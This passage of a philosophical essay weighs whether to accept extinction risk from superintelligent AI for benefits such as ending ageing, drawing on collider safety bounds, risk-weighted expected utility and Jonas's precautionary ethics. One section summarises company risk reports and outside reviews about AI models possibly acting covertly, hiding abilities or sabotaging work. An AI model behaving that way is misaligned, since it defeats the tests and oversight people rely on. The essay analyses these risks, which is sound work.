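Kent points out that a risk of two in a billion a year, repeated for 500 million years, would probably destroy the Earth. Over ten years, the risk is two in 100 million, which multiplied by six billion people still gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts any government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the risk bound by the world's population. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described much weaker bounds, one of them about 1 in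 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the review withdrew such remarks and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

Kent was right to multiply, but the 120 deaths are an upper limit rather than an estimate. The true risk could be zero, and Jaffe and colleagues thought that theory alone ruled out a disaster, because one would require several improbable things to be true at once. Kent bases his own, extremely strict standard on British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaling this up to everyone alive gives a limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers it to 1 in 10²².

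These limits suit an experiment that would give most people only some knowledge of physics. A treatment for ageing might prevent tens of millions of deaths a year, and if only people alive now counted, that benefit would far outweigh 120 expected deaths. Kent partly accepts this kind of objection, but insists that it could only justify the risk, not show that it was negligible.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

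Kent took the bound at face value in order to criticise it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value, because it is the probability of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*),

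where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* given that *A* is true.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious mistake, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change this total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

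One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess about mistakes, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Bomb designers made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected a test at Bikini Atoll to yield 4 to 8 megatons and it yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The collider argument was also flawed, because the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the planet had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the mistake was harmless.

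The chance of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. Jaffe and colleagues note that finding a flaw in the argument from the Moon would not make dangerous strangelets more likely to exist. If physicists already had strong independent reasons to think them impossible, the one-in-a-thousand figure in the example would be far too high. Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments help. They praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which gave three reasons for safety, each of which would still hold if the earlier ones failed.

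A mistake in an argument that AI is 95 percent likely to cause disaster would probably mean that the true risk is lower, whereas almost any mistake in calculating a tiny risk would mean that it is higher. Doubt about the arguments should therefore pull both very high and very low estimates towards the middle, and nobody can be 99.9 percent sure of an argument about how a superintelligence would behave.

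### Estimates without a theory

AI has no equation like the balance of heating and cooling for the bomb, so people rely on judgement. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). A year earlier the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". In 2026 Gan used a scenario with a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of control if development went at full speed, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. At the other extreme, Growiec and Prettner describe a group, many of them economists, who think that both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth are hugely exaggerated.

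In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Clancy used, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts.

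Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Humanity could lose control of the world without dying out, and things could go very badly without either. Growiec and Prettner also separate the chance of extinction this century from the chance of extinction if superintelligent AI arrives, which is the number needed to weigh the gamble. If someone puts the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, attributes all of it to superintelligent AI and thinks there is an even chance that such AI will arrive by 2100, that implies a 10 percent risk from building it.

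But much of the disagreement is real. Clancy gives the tournament's forecasts for several biological disasters, and superforecasters and experts differ more on those with less precedent. For an engineered germ that kills more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, the median forecast is 4 percent among superforecasters and about 10 percent among experts. For the yearly rise in mortality, the experts' figure is about 20 times the superforecasters', and for extinction the gap is wider. Experience cannot settle the disagreement over extinction, because nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of it. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would be resolved by 2024 or 2030, and for predicting other participants' answers.

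*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that such numbers can still be useful, since people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large set of past launches to rely on. A decision about AI cannot wait for perfect numbers, because doing nothing also has consequences. That is a good reason to use rough estimates, but not to treat them as exact.

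### What outside reviewers could confirm

AI companies have begun to publish arguments for the safety of their own models, though they usually state the risk in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk that a model's own harmful actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". People might describe a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million as very low, but if the catastrophe killed everyone, the first would mean about eight million expected deaths at today's population and the second about eight thousand.

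Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a longer argument about misalignment, in which an AI has aims its developers did not intend. It includes claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. This resembles the layered case for the Large Hadron Collider, but the layers are less independent, because if a model could hide its abilities, the tests that support the other claims would also be less reliable.

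In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

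They agreed partly because today's models cannot do very much. An AI able to end ageing would have to be far more capable, so the main evidence for safety weakens as the promised benefit comes closer. This makes such reviews less useful for judging the larger gamble. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on much greater access to private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

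### Would success really end ageing?

The benefit needs a probability as well. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 more years assumes that the risk of death stops rising with age, and nobody has achieved anything like this in any mammal. Some evidence suggests that biology allows it. Naked mole-rats seem to have nearly the same risk of death at every adult age. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon's laboratory doubled the lifespan of tiny roundworms by changing a single gene. In 2009 American researchers reported results from giving mice the drug rapamycin from about 20 months of age. The age by which 90 percent of the mice had died was 14 percent higher for treated females and 9 percent higher for treated males than for untreated mice of the same sex.

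The human evidence is less encouraging. No treatment is known to slow ageing as a whole in people, and nobody has verifiably outlived Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. In 2024 Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen more slowly since 1990 than before. If people gained the same proportion of lifespan as the female mice did, a 73-year life would grow by about ten years. The average person would then have 50 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be 20 percent.

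The case for much larger gains therefore depends on what a superintelligence could discover. In a 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150, citing the near doubling of life expectancy in the twentieth century. That comparison is misleading because much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood and early adulthood, and people who no longer die young still age. A better argument is that ageing is a physical process, so a mind far more capable than ours might learn to repair the damage. This is plausible, but it concerns what intelligence can achieve in general, and we can't derive a date from it.

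The date depends first on when such an AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner list predictions ranging from 2027 to 2047 for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Medical research would then take more time. Doctors could find out within a few years whether a treatment lowers the death rate of 80-year-olds, but nobody could observe its effect on 150-year-olds until some people had reached that age. An AI might shorten the wait with better models of the body, if people trusted them.

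In Bostrom's model, if the cure reached people 30 years after a successful launch and they kept dying at the old rate until then, fewer than half of those now alive would live to receive it. Without discounting, this delay lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to 94 percent, because 1,400 years of life is such a large gain. With his 3 percent discount rate, the delay lowers it from 44 to 13 percent. For anyone who discounts the future, evidence about how soon a cure would come matters nearly as much as evidence about whether it would work.

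### When the range includes the break-even risk

If the evidence cannot support a single probability, people can use a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Someone might say that the risk lies between 2 and 20 percent, then work out the expected value of each choice at every probability in that range. If one choice has the highest expected value throughout the range, it is the best choice.

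On the scale of the earlier examples, a person who values the continuation of humanity at 260 units would value declining at 270 and success at 300, so their break-even risk is 10 percent. Going ahead has an expected value of 294 at a risk of 2 percent, which is better than declining, and 240 at a risk of 20 percent, which is worse. Because the probabilities they consider reasonable include risks both below and above 10 percent, neither choice is better at all of them.

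The same range is precise enough for some other people. It lies far below 97 percent, the break-even risk that Bostrom derived for those who care only about present people and do not discount. Even if they thought success had just a 1 percent chance of giving them 1,400 years and would otherwise add nothing, their break-even risk would be about 25 percent, still above the whole range. The answer is equally clear in the other direction for someone who counts a billion years of future generations and so has a break-even risk of one in 700,000. More exact forecasts would mainly help people whose values fall between these two groups. Deciding when to go ahead is harder for everybody, because it also depends on how fast research can lower the risk, which is at least as uncertain as the risk itself.

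Averaging the two ends of the range does not settle the decision, because the result depends on which kind of average is used. The ordinary average of 2 and 20 percent is 11 percent, just above the break-even risk in the example. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for numbers that differ by large factors, is about 6 percent, well below the break-even risk. The evidence about AI gives no reason to prefer either average.

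The philosopher Adam Elga objects that imprecise probabilities permit foolish choices. Suppose you think the chance of an event is between 10 and 80 percent, and you are offered two bets. The first pays $15 if the event does not happen and costs $10 if it does. The second has the same stakes with the outcomes reversed. Each bet looks good at some probabilities in your range and bad at others, so it seems you may refuse either. But if you refuse both, you turn down a certain gain of $5. The usual reply is that people should judge the two bets as a package, much as a government with incomplete preferences has to remember the plans it has already rejected. That answers Elga's example, but decisions about technology rarely come in such pairs.

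A range also shows which new evidence is worth waiting for. In the example, research showing that the risk is at most 8 percent would make going ahead the better choice across the whole remaining range, and research showing that it is at least 12 percent would make declining the better choice. Until then, a cautious person might judge each choice by its least favourable probability, and so decline. The evidence does not require this caution. It has to come from an attitude to risk, and expected utility does not allow extra weight for the worst case. Someone who thinks that even a range claims too much needs a rule that uses no probabilities.

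## Must a rational chooser maximise expected value when everything is at stake?

Giving extra weight to the worst case breaks the rule of maximising expected utility. Whether that is irrational depends on how good the reasons for the rule are.

### Why follow the rule at all?

The main argument is that people should ignore whatever two gambles have in common. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a set of choices that tests this idea. In the version that Mogensen (2022) gives in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, somebody draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are:

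| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

A and B pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, so the choice between them should depend only on the last eleven tickets. The same is true of C and D. On those eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C. Applied to humanity's survival, the principle implies that removing one percentage point of risk is worth the same whether the total risk is 1 percent or 90 percent.

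Most people prefer B to A but C to D. They like the certainty of a million dollars, but if they will probably win nothing anyway, they would rather try for five million. Defenders of expected utility call this a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks it can be rational, because people may care about how a gamble's possible results are spread as well as about each result on its own.

A more popular defence of expected utility appeals to the long run. Suppose a coin toss wins you $300 on heads and costs you $100 on tails. After 1,000 tosses you will almost certainly be about $100,000 ahead, because the average of many independent results comes very close to the expected value. Someone who always takes the bet with the highest expected value should therefore end up better off than someone who does not.

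This defence fails if a loss prevents any further bets. Suppose that each use of a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise doubles the value of the future. The expected value of the future rises by 80 percent with every use. After 20 uses it is more than 120,000 times what it was at the start, but the chance that anyone is still alive is 12 percent. After 50 uses that chance is about half of one percent. Repeating the gamble therefore makes extinction almost certain instead of averaging out good and bad luck.

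The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to the long-run argument because people live only once and make too few decisions for their luck to average out. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, finds this plausible for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices. Countless people make decisions that affect how the world goes, so even if each of them makes only a few, a policy of maximising expected value may work out well for the group. This reasoning works for charitable donations, where one failed project leaves the others running, but not for extinction, where one person's failure ends everyone's series of decisions. Wilkinson adds in a note that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, so perhaps the results would average out over many civilisations, though that would be little comfort to anyone who cares about this one.

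Expected utility can still be defended even though the long-run defence fails, because the argument about the tickets applies to a single draw. But a person who rejects that argument cannot be persuaded by pointing to what happens over repeated bets in a casino.

### Counting the worst outcome for more

Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, begins with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. List the outcomes from worst to best as *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *q*ₖ be the chance of getting an outcome at least as good as *x*ₖ. The value of the gamble is then

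*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*q*₂) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*q*ₙ) × [*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

Here *u* is utility, and *r* is a risk function expressing the person's attitude to risk. It rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person might instead use *r*(*q*) = *q*², which gives a 50 percent chance of an improvement a weight of only 25 percent.

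Suppose a person can have 40 certain years of life or gamble them for 1,400, with death as the only other outcome, and that every year is worth the same. If they maximise expected value, they can accept a risk of death of up to 97 percent. If they instead square the chance of success, *q*, the gamble is worth *q*² × 1,400 years. This equals 40 years when *q* is about 17 percent, so they can accept a risk of up to 83 percent. If success would bring only 60 years, the two limits are 33 percent and about 18 percent.

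Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that risk-averse people may reasonably care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. Squaring probabilities makes the worse half count three times as much. The last column of the table extends Buchak's suggested limit to other probabilities by raising *q* to a power of about 2.6.

| Choice | Expected value | Squared chances | Near Buchak's limit |
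|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years, or a chance of 1,400 | 97% | 83% | 75% |
| 40 years, or a chance of 60 | 33% | 18% | 15% |
| 270 units, or a chance of 300 (humanity's continuation worth 260) | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Present lives and a billion years of later generations | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 1.9 million |

When the acceptable risk is already small, squaring roughly halves it. But even someone near Buchak's limit should accept a 75 percent risk of losing 40 years for a chance at 1,400. In the table, valuing humanity's continuation as well as one's own years changes the acceptable risk far more than risk aversion does. Risk aversion alone is therefore not enough to explain why most people would find a 75 percent risk of extinction outrageous.

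Uncertainty about the length of life can make the rule a little stricter. The 1,400 years is an average, and with a constant yearly risk of death, half of those who survived the gamble would die within about 970 years. Someone who squares probabilities values such a lifespan at only half its average. If their present 40 years were certain, the highest risk they would accept would therefore fall from 83 to 76 percent. If those 40 years were just as uncertain, both lifespans would lose half their value and the limit would stay at 83 percent.

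When there are only two outcomes and one is worth nothing, squaring the chance of success gives the same limits as expected utility with a utility function that rises with the square root of years. The two rules differ when people already face other risks. For someone who squares probabilities, lowering the chance of survival from 100 to 99 percent removes about ten times as much value as lowering it from 10 to 9 percent. Such a person would sacrifice a great deal to keep a safe world perfectly safe, but might care little about one more danger in a world that was probably doomed.

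### Caution in favour of extinction

Extinction has been the worst outcome considered so far. But if the future might bring something worse, giving extra weight to the worst case can favour ending the species. Pettigrew (2022) uses a simple model to show how in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

A donor with a large sum of money can keep it, give it to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that raises the chance of a painless extinction by the same amount. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy human life, so ten billion people living such lives for a billion years would produce 10¹⁹ units. Pettigrew assumes that equally intense misery would be as bad as this happiness is good. The last column shows the weight each future gets, before any donation, from a person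 who takes the probability of an outcome at least that good and raises it to the power of 1.5.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 1.5 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

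Preventing extinction makes the other three futures more likely in proportion to their present chances. The Happy Future Fund clearly has the highest expected utility, because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one. The donation is worth about a billion happy years, while Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of ordinary life.

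The risk-averse weights reverse this result. The miserable future now counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, so making both more likely does more harm than good. The Quiet End Foundation is then the best choice, followed by keeping the money. The risk aversion behind these weights is not extreme. Someone with it would value a 50 percent chance of seeing 100 new bird species about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

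Pettigrew tests the argument by changing its assumptions. At a power of 1.5, it holds whatever the probability of extinction, and even if art, science and other achievements make the happy future up to 2.5 times as good. It is less robust if the Happy Future Fund spends money on making the future better as well as longer. Pettigrew does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction, and leaves open whether the fault lies in the theory of value, the ethics or somewhere else.

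The probability assigned to a long, miserable future is a weak point in the model. If it were one in a billion instead of one in ten million, the same equations would imply that preventing extinction is better at any reasonable degree of risk aversion, because the gain in ordinary, mediocre lives would outweigh the added danger of misery. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities for such an event. The model does show that a cautious person cannot judge a technology by its risk of extinction alone, since a cure for ageing, for example, might also keep a tyrant in power, and the tyrant's victims alive, for centuries.

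### Two replies

Pettigrew also defends a stronger conclusion, that even people who are not risk-averse should favour the Quiet End Foundation. He argues that a choice that affects others should reflect their attitudes to risk, with extra weight for the cautious. Whose attitudes should govern the choice is partly a question about who may decide for everyone, but Mogensen argues that Pettigrew's reasoning fails even on its own terms.

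Suppose two people both square probabilities when they evaluate a gamble. Each has a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Each values the toss at a quarter of 11, or 2.75, which is less than 5, so both would refuse it. But the toss is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11, so a planner who applies their shared attitude to risk to the total will toss the coin against the wishes of both. Pettigrew answered a similar objection by pointing out that any theory that maximises total welfare will sometimes go against a unanimous preference. Mogensen accepts this, but replies that such a theory cannot then be defended as a way of respecting people's attitudes to risk.

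The planner could instead work out how good the gamble is for each person separately and add up the results. Mogensen thinks this fails for future generations, because many future people will exist in some outcomes and not in others. A person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so the formula lacks a value for the outcomes in which they don't exist. This seems a serious problem for Pettigrew's stronger conclusion, but it does not affect the weaker one, because that concerns a person who uses their own attitude to risk.

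Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, raise practical objections that apply to both conclusions. Someone who dreads a long miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely if both reduce the chance of misery equally. They also doubt that painless, voluntary extinction is possible, since it would require everyone to stop having children. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or a rush towards dangerous AI, could leave survivors in a worse world. Superintelligent AI might take power from people without killing them, so gambling on it is a poor way to avoid lasting misery.

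They also describe a case in which Buchak's rule has strange implications. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that all civilisations become dystopias and a 70 percent chance that they all become utopias. A dystopia is worth −100, a utopia 100 and an empty planet 0. Someone who squares probabilities values one such civilisation at −2, and so would rather have an empty planet. Humanity can die out at once, leaving a neighbouring planet to develop on its own, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it reach that planet and prevent civilisation there too. Dying out at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting can only help to prevent a gamble that the person rejects, yet the rule ranks it worse, because adding a middling possibility takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. That should worry anyone who hopes to use the rule to decide when to launch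 a dangerous technology, since the purpose of waiting is to gain new ways of avoiding disaster.

### The devil's tickets

Expected value has a different problem when the possible gains are enormous. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates it with a person on their deathbed. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9 percent, and they accept. Each later exchange again multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and they die that night.

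Every exchange looked like a bargain, but the whole series was a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, meaning that it would give up any sure good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough prize.
- It is timid, meaning that in some cases no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
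- It is non-transitive, meaning that it can rank one gamble above a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third.

If a theory is never timid, some larger prize will always justify the next small drop in probability. If it is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think the paradox makes doing so a little more reasonable.

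Buchak's rule allows for ordinary risk aversion, but it still favours reckless gambles when the prize is large enough. A person who treats all years equally and maximises expected value would exchange 40 sure years for a one-in-a-billion chance of slightly more than 40 billion. If they square the probabilities, as Buchak's rule permits, they would still take the gamble once the prize exceeded about 40 billion billion years.

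### An endless life and a vast future

A reckless person would prefer a tiny chance of a sufficiently long happy life to a guaranteed 40 years. An endless happy life is better than any finite one, so to get it they should accept any risk short of certain death. A cure for ageing alone would not make life endless, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that such a person doesn't need good evidence that the prize is attainable, only a chance above zero. They imagine descendants who must choose between building a utopia and researching ways to obtain infinite value. The descendants would spend nearly everything on the research although it is almost certainly hopeless, and would continue even as they grew more certain that it would fail.

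The same reasoning applies to the size of the stake. The vaccine programme described earlier would save ten million lives and add one in a trillion to the chance of extinction. If humanity would otherwise keep its present size for a billion years, the expected loss from the added risk is about 8 million years of life. The lives saved add about 400 million years, even at only 40 years each, so the programme is clearly worthwhile. But if people would otherwise settle the Virgo Supercluster and reach Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ people alive at once, the expected loss is about 10³⁵ years, and maximising expected value rules out the programme. When the future at stake is big enough, maximising expected value comes close to giving survival absolute priority, which has unacceptable results.

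This willingness to let tiny chances of vast value outweigh everything else is usually called fanaticism, and it therefore favours neither side in general. Under it, someone who cares only about their own endless life should accept almost any gamble, while someone who cares about a vast future should accept almost none. If both goods could be infinite, only the chance of infinite value would matter, and the billions who might die in the meantime would affect the choice at most when the options offered equal chances of it.

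Wilkinson nevertheless thinks that people should accept fanaticism, because the alternatives are worse. Fanaticism would favour spending $2,000 on research into computers made of an exotic form of matter over spending it on mosquito nets that will certainly save one life, because the research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson agrees that this choice looks absurd but distrusts that reaction, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all.

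That is a fair reason to distrust intuitions about one chance in a trillion. But people may also sensibly doubt that anyone can tell one chance in a trillion from none. Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern the two usual ways of avoiding fanaticism, which are capping value and ignoring very small probabilities.

### What a ceiling costs

If a further *N* years of life are worth *N*/(*N* + 100), no life, however long, is worth more than 1. Forty years are then worth about 0.29 and 1,400 years about 0.93. The break-even risk is 69 percent for a life of 1,400 years and rises only to 71 percent for an endless one. Jones's limit on what wealth can add and pure time discounting have similar effects.

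This formula makes people timid. A person who could already expect a million years would refuse a risk of 1 in 5,000 to live forever. Beckstead and Thomas give a stranger case. A coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another toss gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10¹⁰ years are already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and the first toss is better.

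A ceiling on the value of the whole world has a worse consequence, because how close the world is to the ceiling depends on things nobody can now affect. If ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy had contained enough happy lives, human extinction would hardly matter today. People would have to study ancient Egypt before deciding how much risk to take with humanity. Wilkinson finds this absurd, and I agree.

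The objection is much weaker against a limit on the value of one person's life. Someone who has already lived 900 good years plausibly has less to gain from another century than a child has, and Williams would have set the limit far lower. A person can therefore limit the value of a very long life without limiting the value of humanity's survival, which favours caution for anyone who cares about future generations. The limit gives a defender of the total view less reason for caution, because they would add up the benefits to as many long-lived people as the technology could support.

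### What ignoring small chances costs

Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, but how small a probability is depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. "Ten more happy years" might have a 50 percent chance, while each exact way those years could go has a chance below any sensible threshold. Anyone who ignored all of them would see no reason to want the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from best to worst and ignoring only the extremes at each end, except to break ties.

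The repaired rule still depends on an arbitrary threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the rule ranks a slightly higher chance of saving one life above a slightly lower chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives. And because the rule places no limit on value, it still requires people to give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a big enough prize, which is hardly less reckless than doing so at odds of 1 in 100,000.

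Wilkinson also objects that rejecting fanaticism can lead to inconsistency. Given the right kind of uncertainty about how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, a person who rejects fanaticism may have to rank a risky option above a safe one, because it offers a better chance of reaching every possible total for the world. Yet they know that if they learned the truth about the Indus Valley, whatever it was, they would no longer rank the risky option higher. It seems irrational to hold a ranking that you know you would abandon whatever you learned. The objection is ingenious, but it requires a very particular pattern of uncertainty about the past, and I find it less worrying than a duty to spend everything on hopeless research.

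Ignoring small chances would also undo Pettigrew's argument. Ignoring chances below 1 in 1,000,000 removes the long miserable future from the model but keeps the long happy one, so even a risk-averse person should prefer to prevent extinction. Ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 removes both, and preventing extinction is still better because mediocre lives are better than none.

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness returns if people who are unsure which of these theories is right use expected utility to handle their uncertainty. If one of the theories puts no limit on value, the combination has no limit either, however little they believe in that theory. They can avoid this by following the theory they find most probable. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox by comparing decision theory to a tool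 that breaks when values are huge, and he argues that people may then put it down without being irrational.

This response leaves open how large a value must be before expected value reasoning fails. But most of the gambles considered so far are well short of that point. Accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction for a few more centuries of life involves neither a tiny probability nor an infinite prize. Anyone who rejects expected value there needs another reason, such as risk aversion or a belief that some things should never be gambled with.

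## Is there a stake that may never be risked?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born American philosopher, thought that humanity itself may never be risked. The central rule of his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, is that the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in human action. According to Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Jonas considered the mere possibility of the worst outcome sufficient and its probability not decisive. On this view, the break-even risk is zero, whatever the technology promises.

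The word "essence" extends Jonas's ban beyond threats to survival. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), he asked whether people should produce happiness by stimulating the brain directly, regardless of whether there is anything to be happy about. He thought each such shortcut takes away some of people's dignity. Pearce's programme of engineered bliss might therefore break Jonas's rule even if it killed nobody.

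### Why must humanity go on?

Jonas thought a person could accept the gamble without being illogical. Immanuel Kant had tested actions by asking whether everyone could act the same way without contradiction. Jonas pointed out that sacrificing the existence of later generations for the happiness of present ones involves no contradiction. If the sacrifice is wrong, the reason must come from outside logic, and Jonas thought it could only be metaphysical.

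Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, explains the metaphysics behind Jonas's view. Jonas argued that every living thing works to keep itself alive, so its own survival is a purpose for it, and purposes therefore exist in nature and not only in human minds. He held that a world with purposes is infinitely better than one without them, and that what is good in itself ought to exist. He concluded that human beings, as the only species able to take responsibility for this good, have a duty to go on existing.

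Bertrand objects that the argument is close to circular, because Jonas describes nature in terms that already contain the value he wants to derive from it. I think it also proves too little. A dying patient's struggle to stay alive is the kind of purpose Jonas starts from, and nothing in the argument shows that humanity's survival must override it however small the risk.

Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, also finds Jonas's argument untenable and offers a replacement. He argues that anyone who believes an ethical principle is binding must also want to preserve the conditions under which somebody can follow it. Frick's comparison with promises counts against this, since a person can think promises are binding without thinking there must always be people to make them. Even if Tiarsmith is right, he has shown only that we have a duty to preserve humanity, not that this duty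 outweighs every other.

Consent cannot be what finally matters to Jonas, although it would be a simpler ground because nobody can ask future people whether they accept the risk. He did complain in 1972 that the unborn have no lobby. But according to Claremont Review of Books, he held that we should consult an obligation that stands above both us and our successors, rather than their wishes, which we may have shaped ourselves. If later generations had lost their dignity and did not protest, their silence would be "the gravest accusation". By this standard, even a unanimous vote could not make the gamble permissible.

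### Listening to the prophets of doom

Jonas also wanted decision-makers to give prophecies of doom more of a hearing than prophecies of salvation, because people's power to change the world has outgrown their ability to predict the results. Gabriel's *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (2018), a university handout of excerpts from the German edition, includes the passage. Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". He thought people should imagine distant disasters vividly enough to be moved by them, and should not mock the alarmists if a disaster fails to arrive, since the warning was meant to prevent it.

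The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports Harris and Holm's objection that people who systematically discount the evidence on one side get a distorted picture of the world, which may do more harm than good. One reply is that only regulators need to lean towards forecasts of harm, because their job is to prevent it, while scientists should keep seeking the truth.

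But regulators also need to know which danger is greater. Suppose an official thinks that superintelligence carries a 5 percent risk of extinction and treats it as 20 percent to be safe. Going without superintelligence also carries risks, such as an engineered pandemic that it could have stopped. If the official exaggerates those too, the comparison is no clearer than before. It seems better to use unexaggerated estimates and apply caution when making the decision.

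Giving priority to bad forecasts would not by itself ban gambling with humanity's survival. If forecasts of the extinction risk range from 2 to 20 percent, someone whose break-even risk is 97 percent will go ahead even when they act on the 20 percent forecast. To justify a ban, Jonas needs the separate rule that humanity may never be put at stake.

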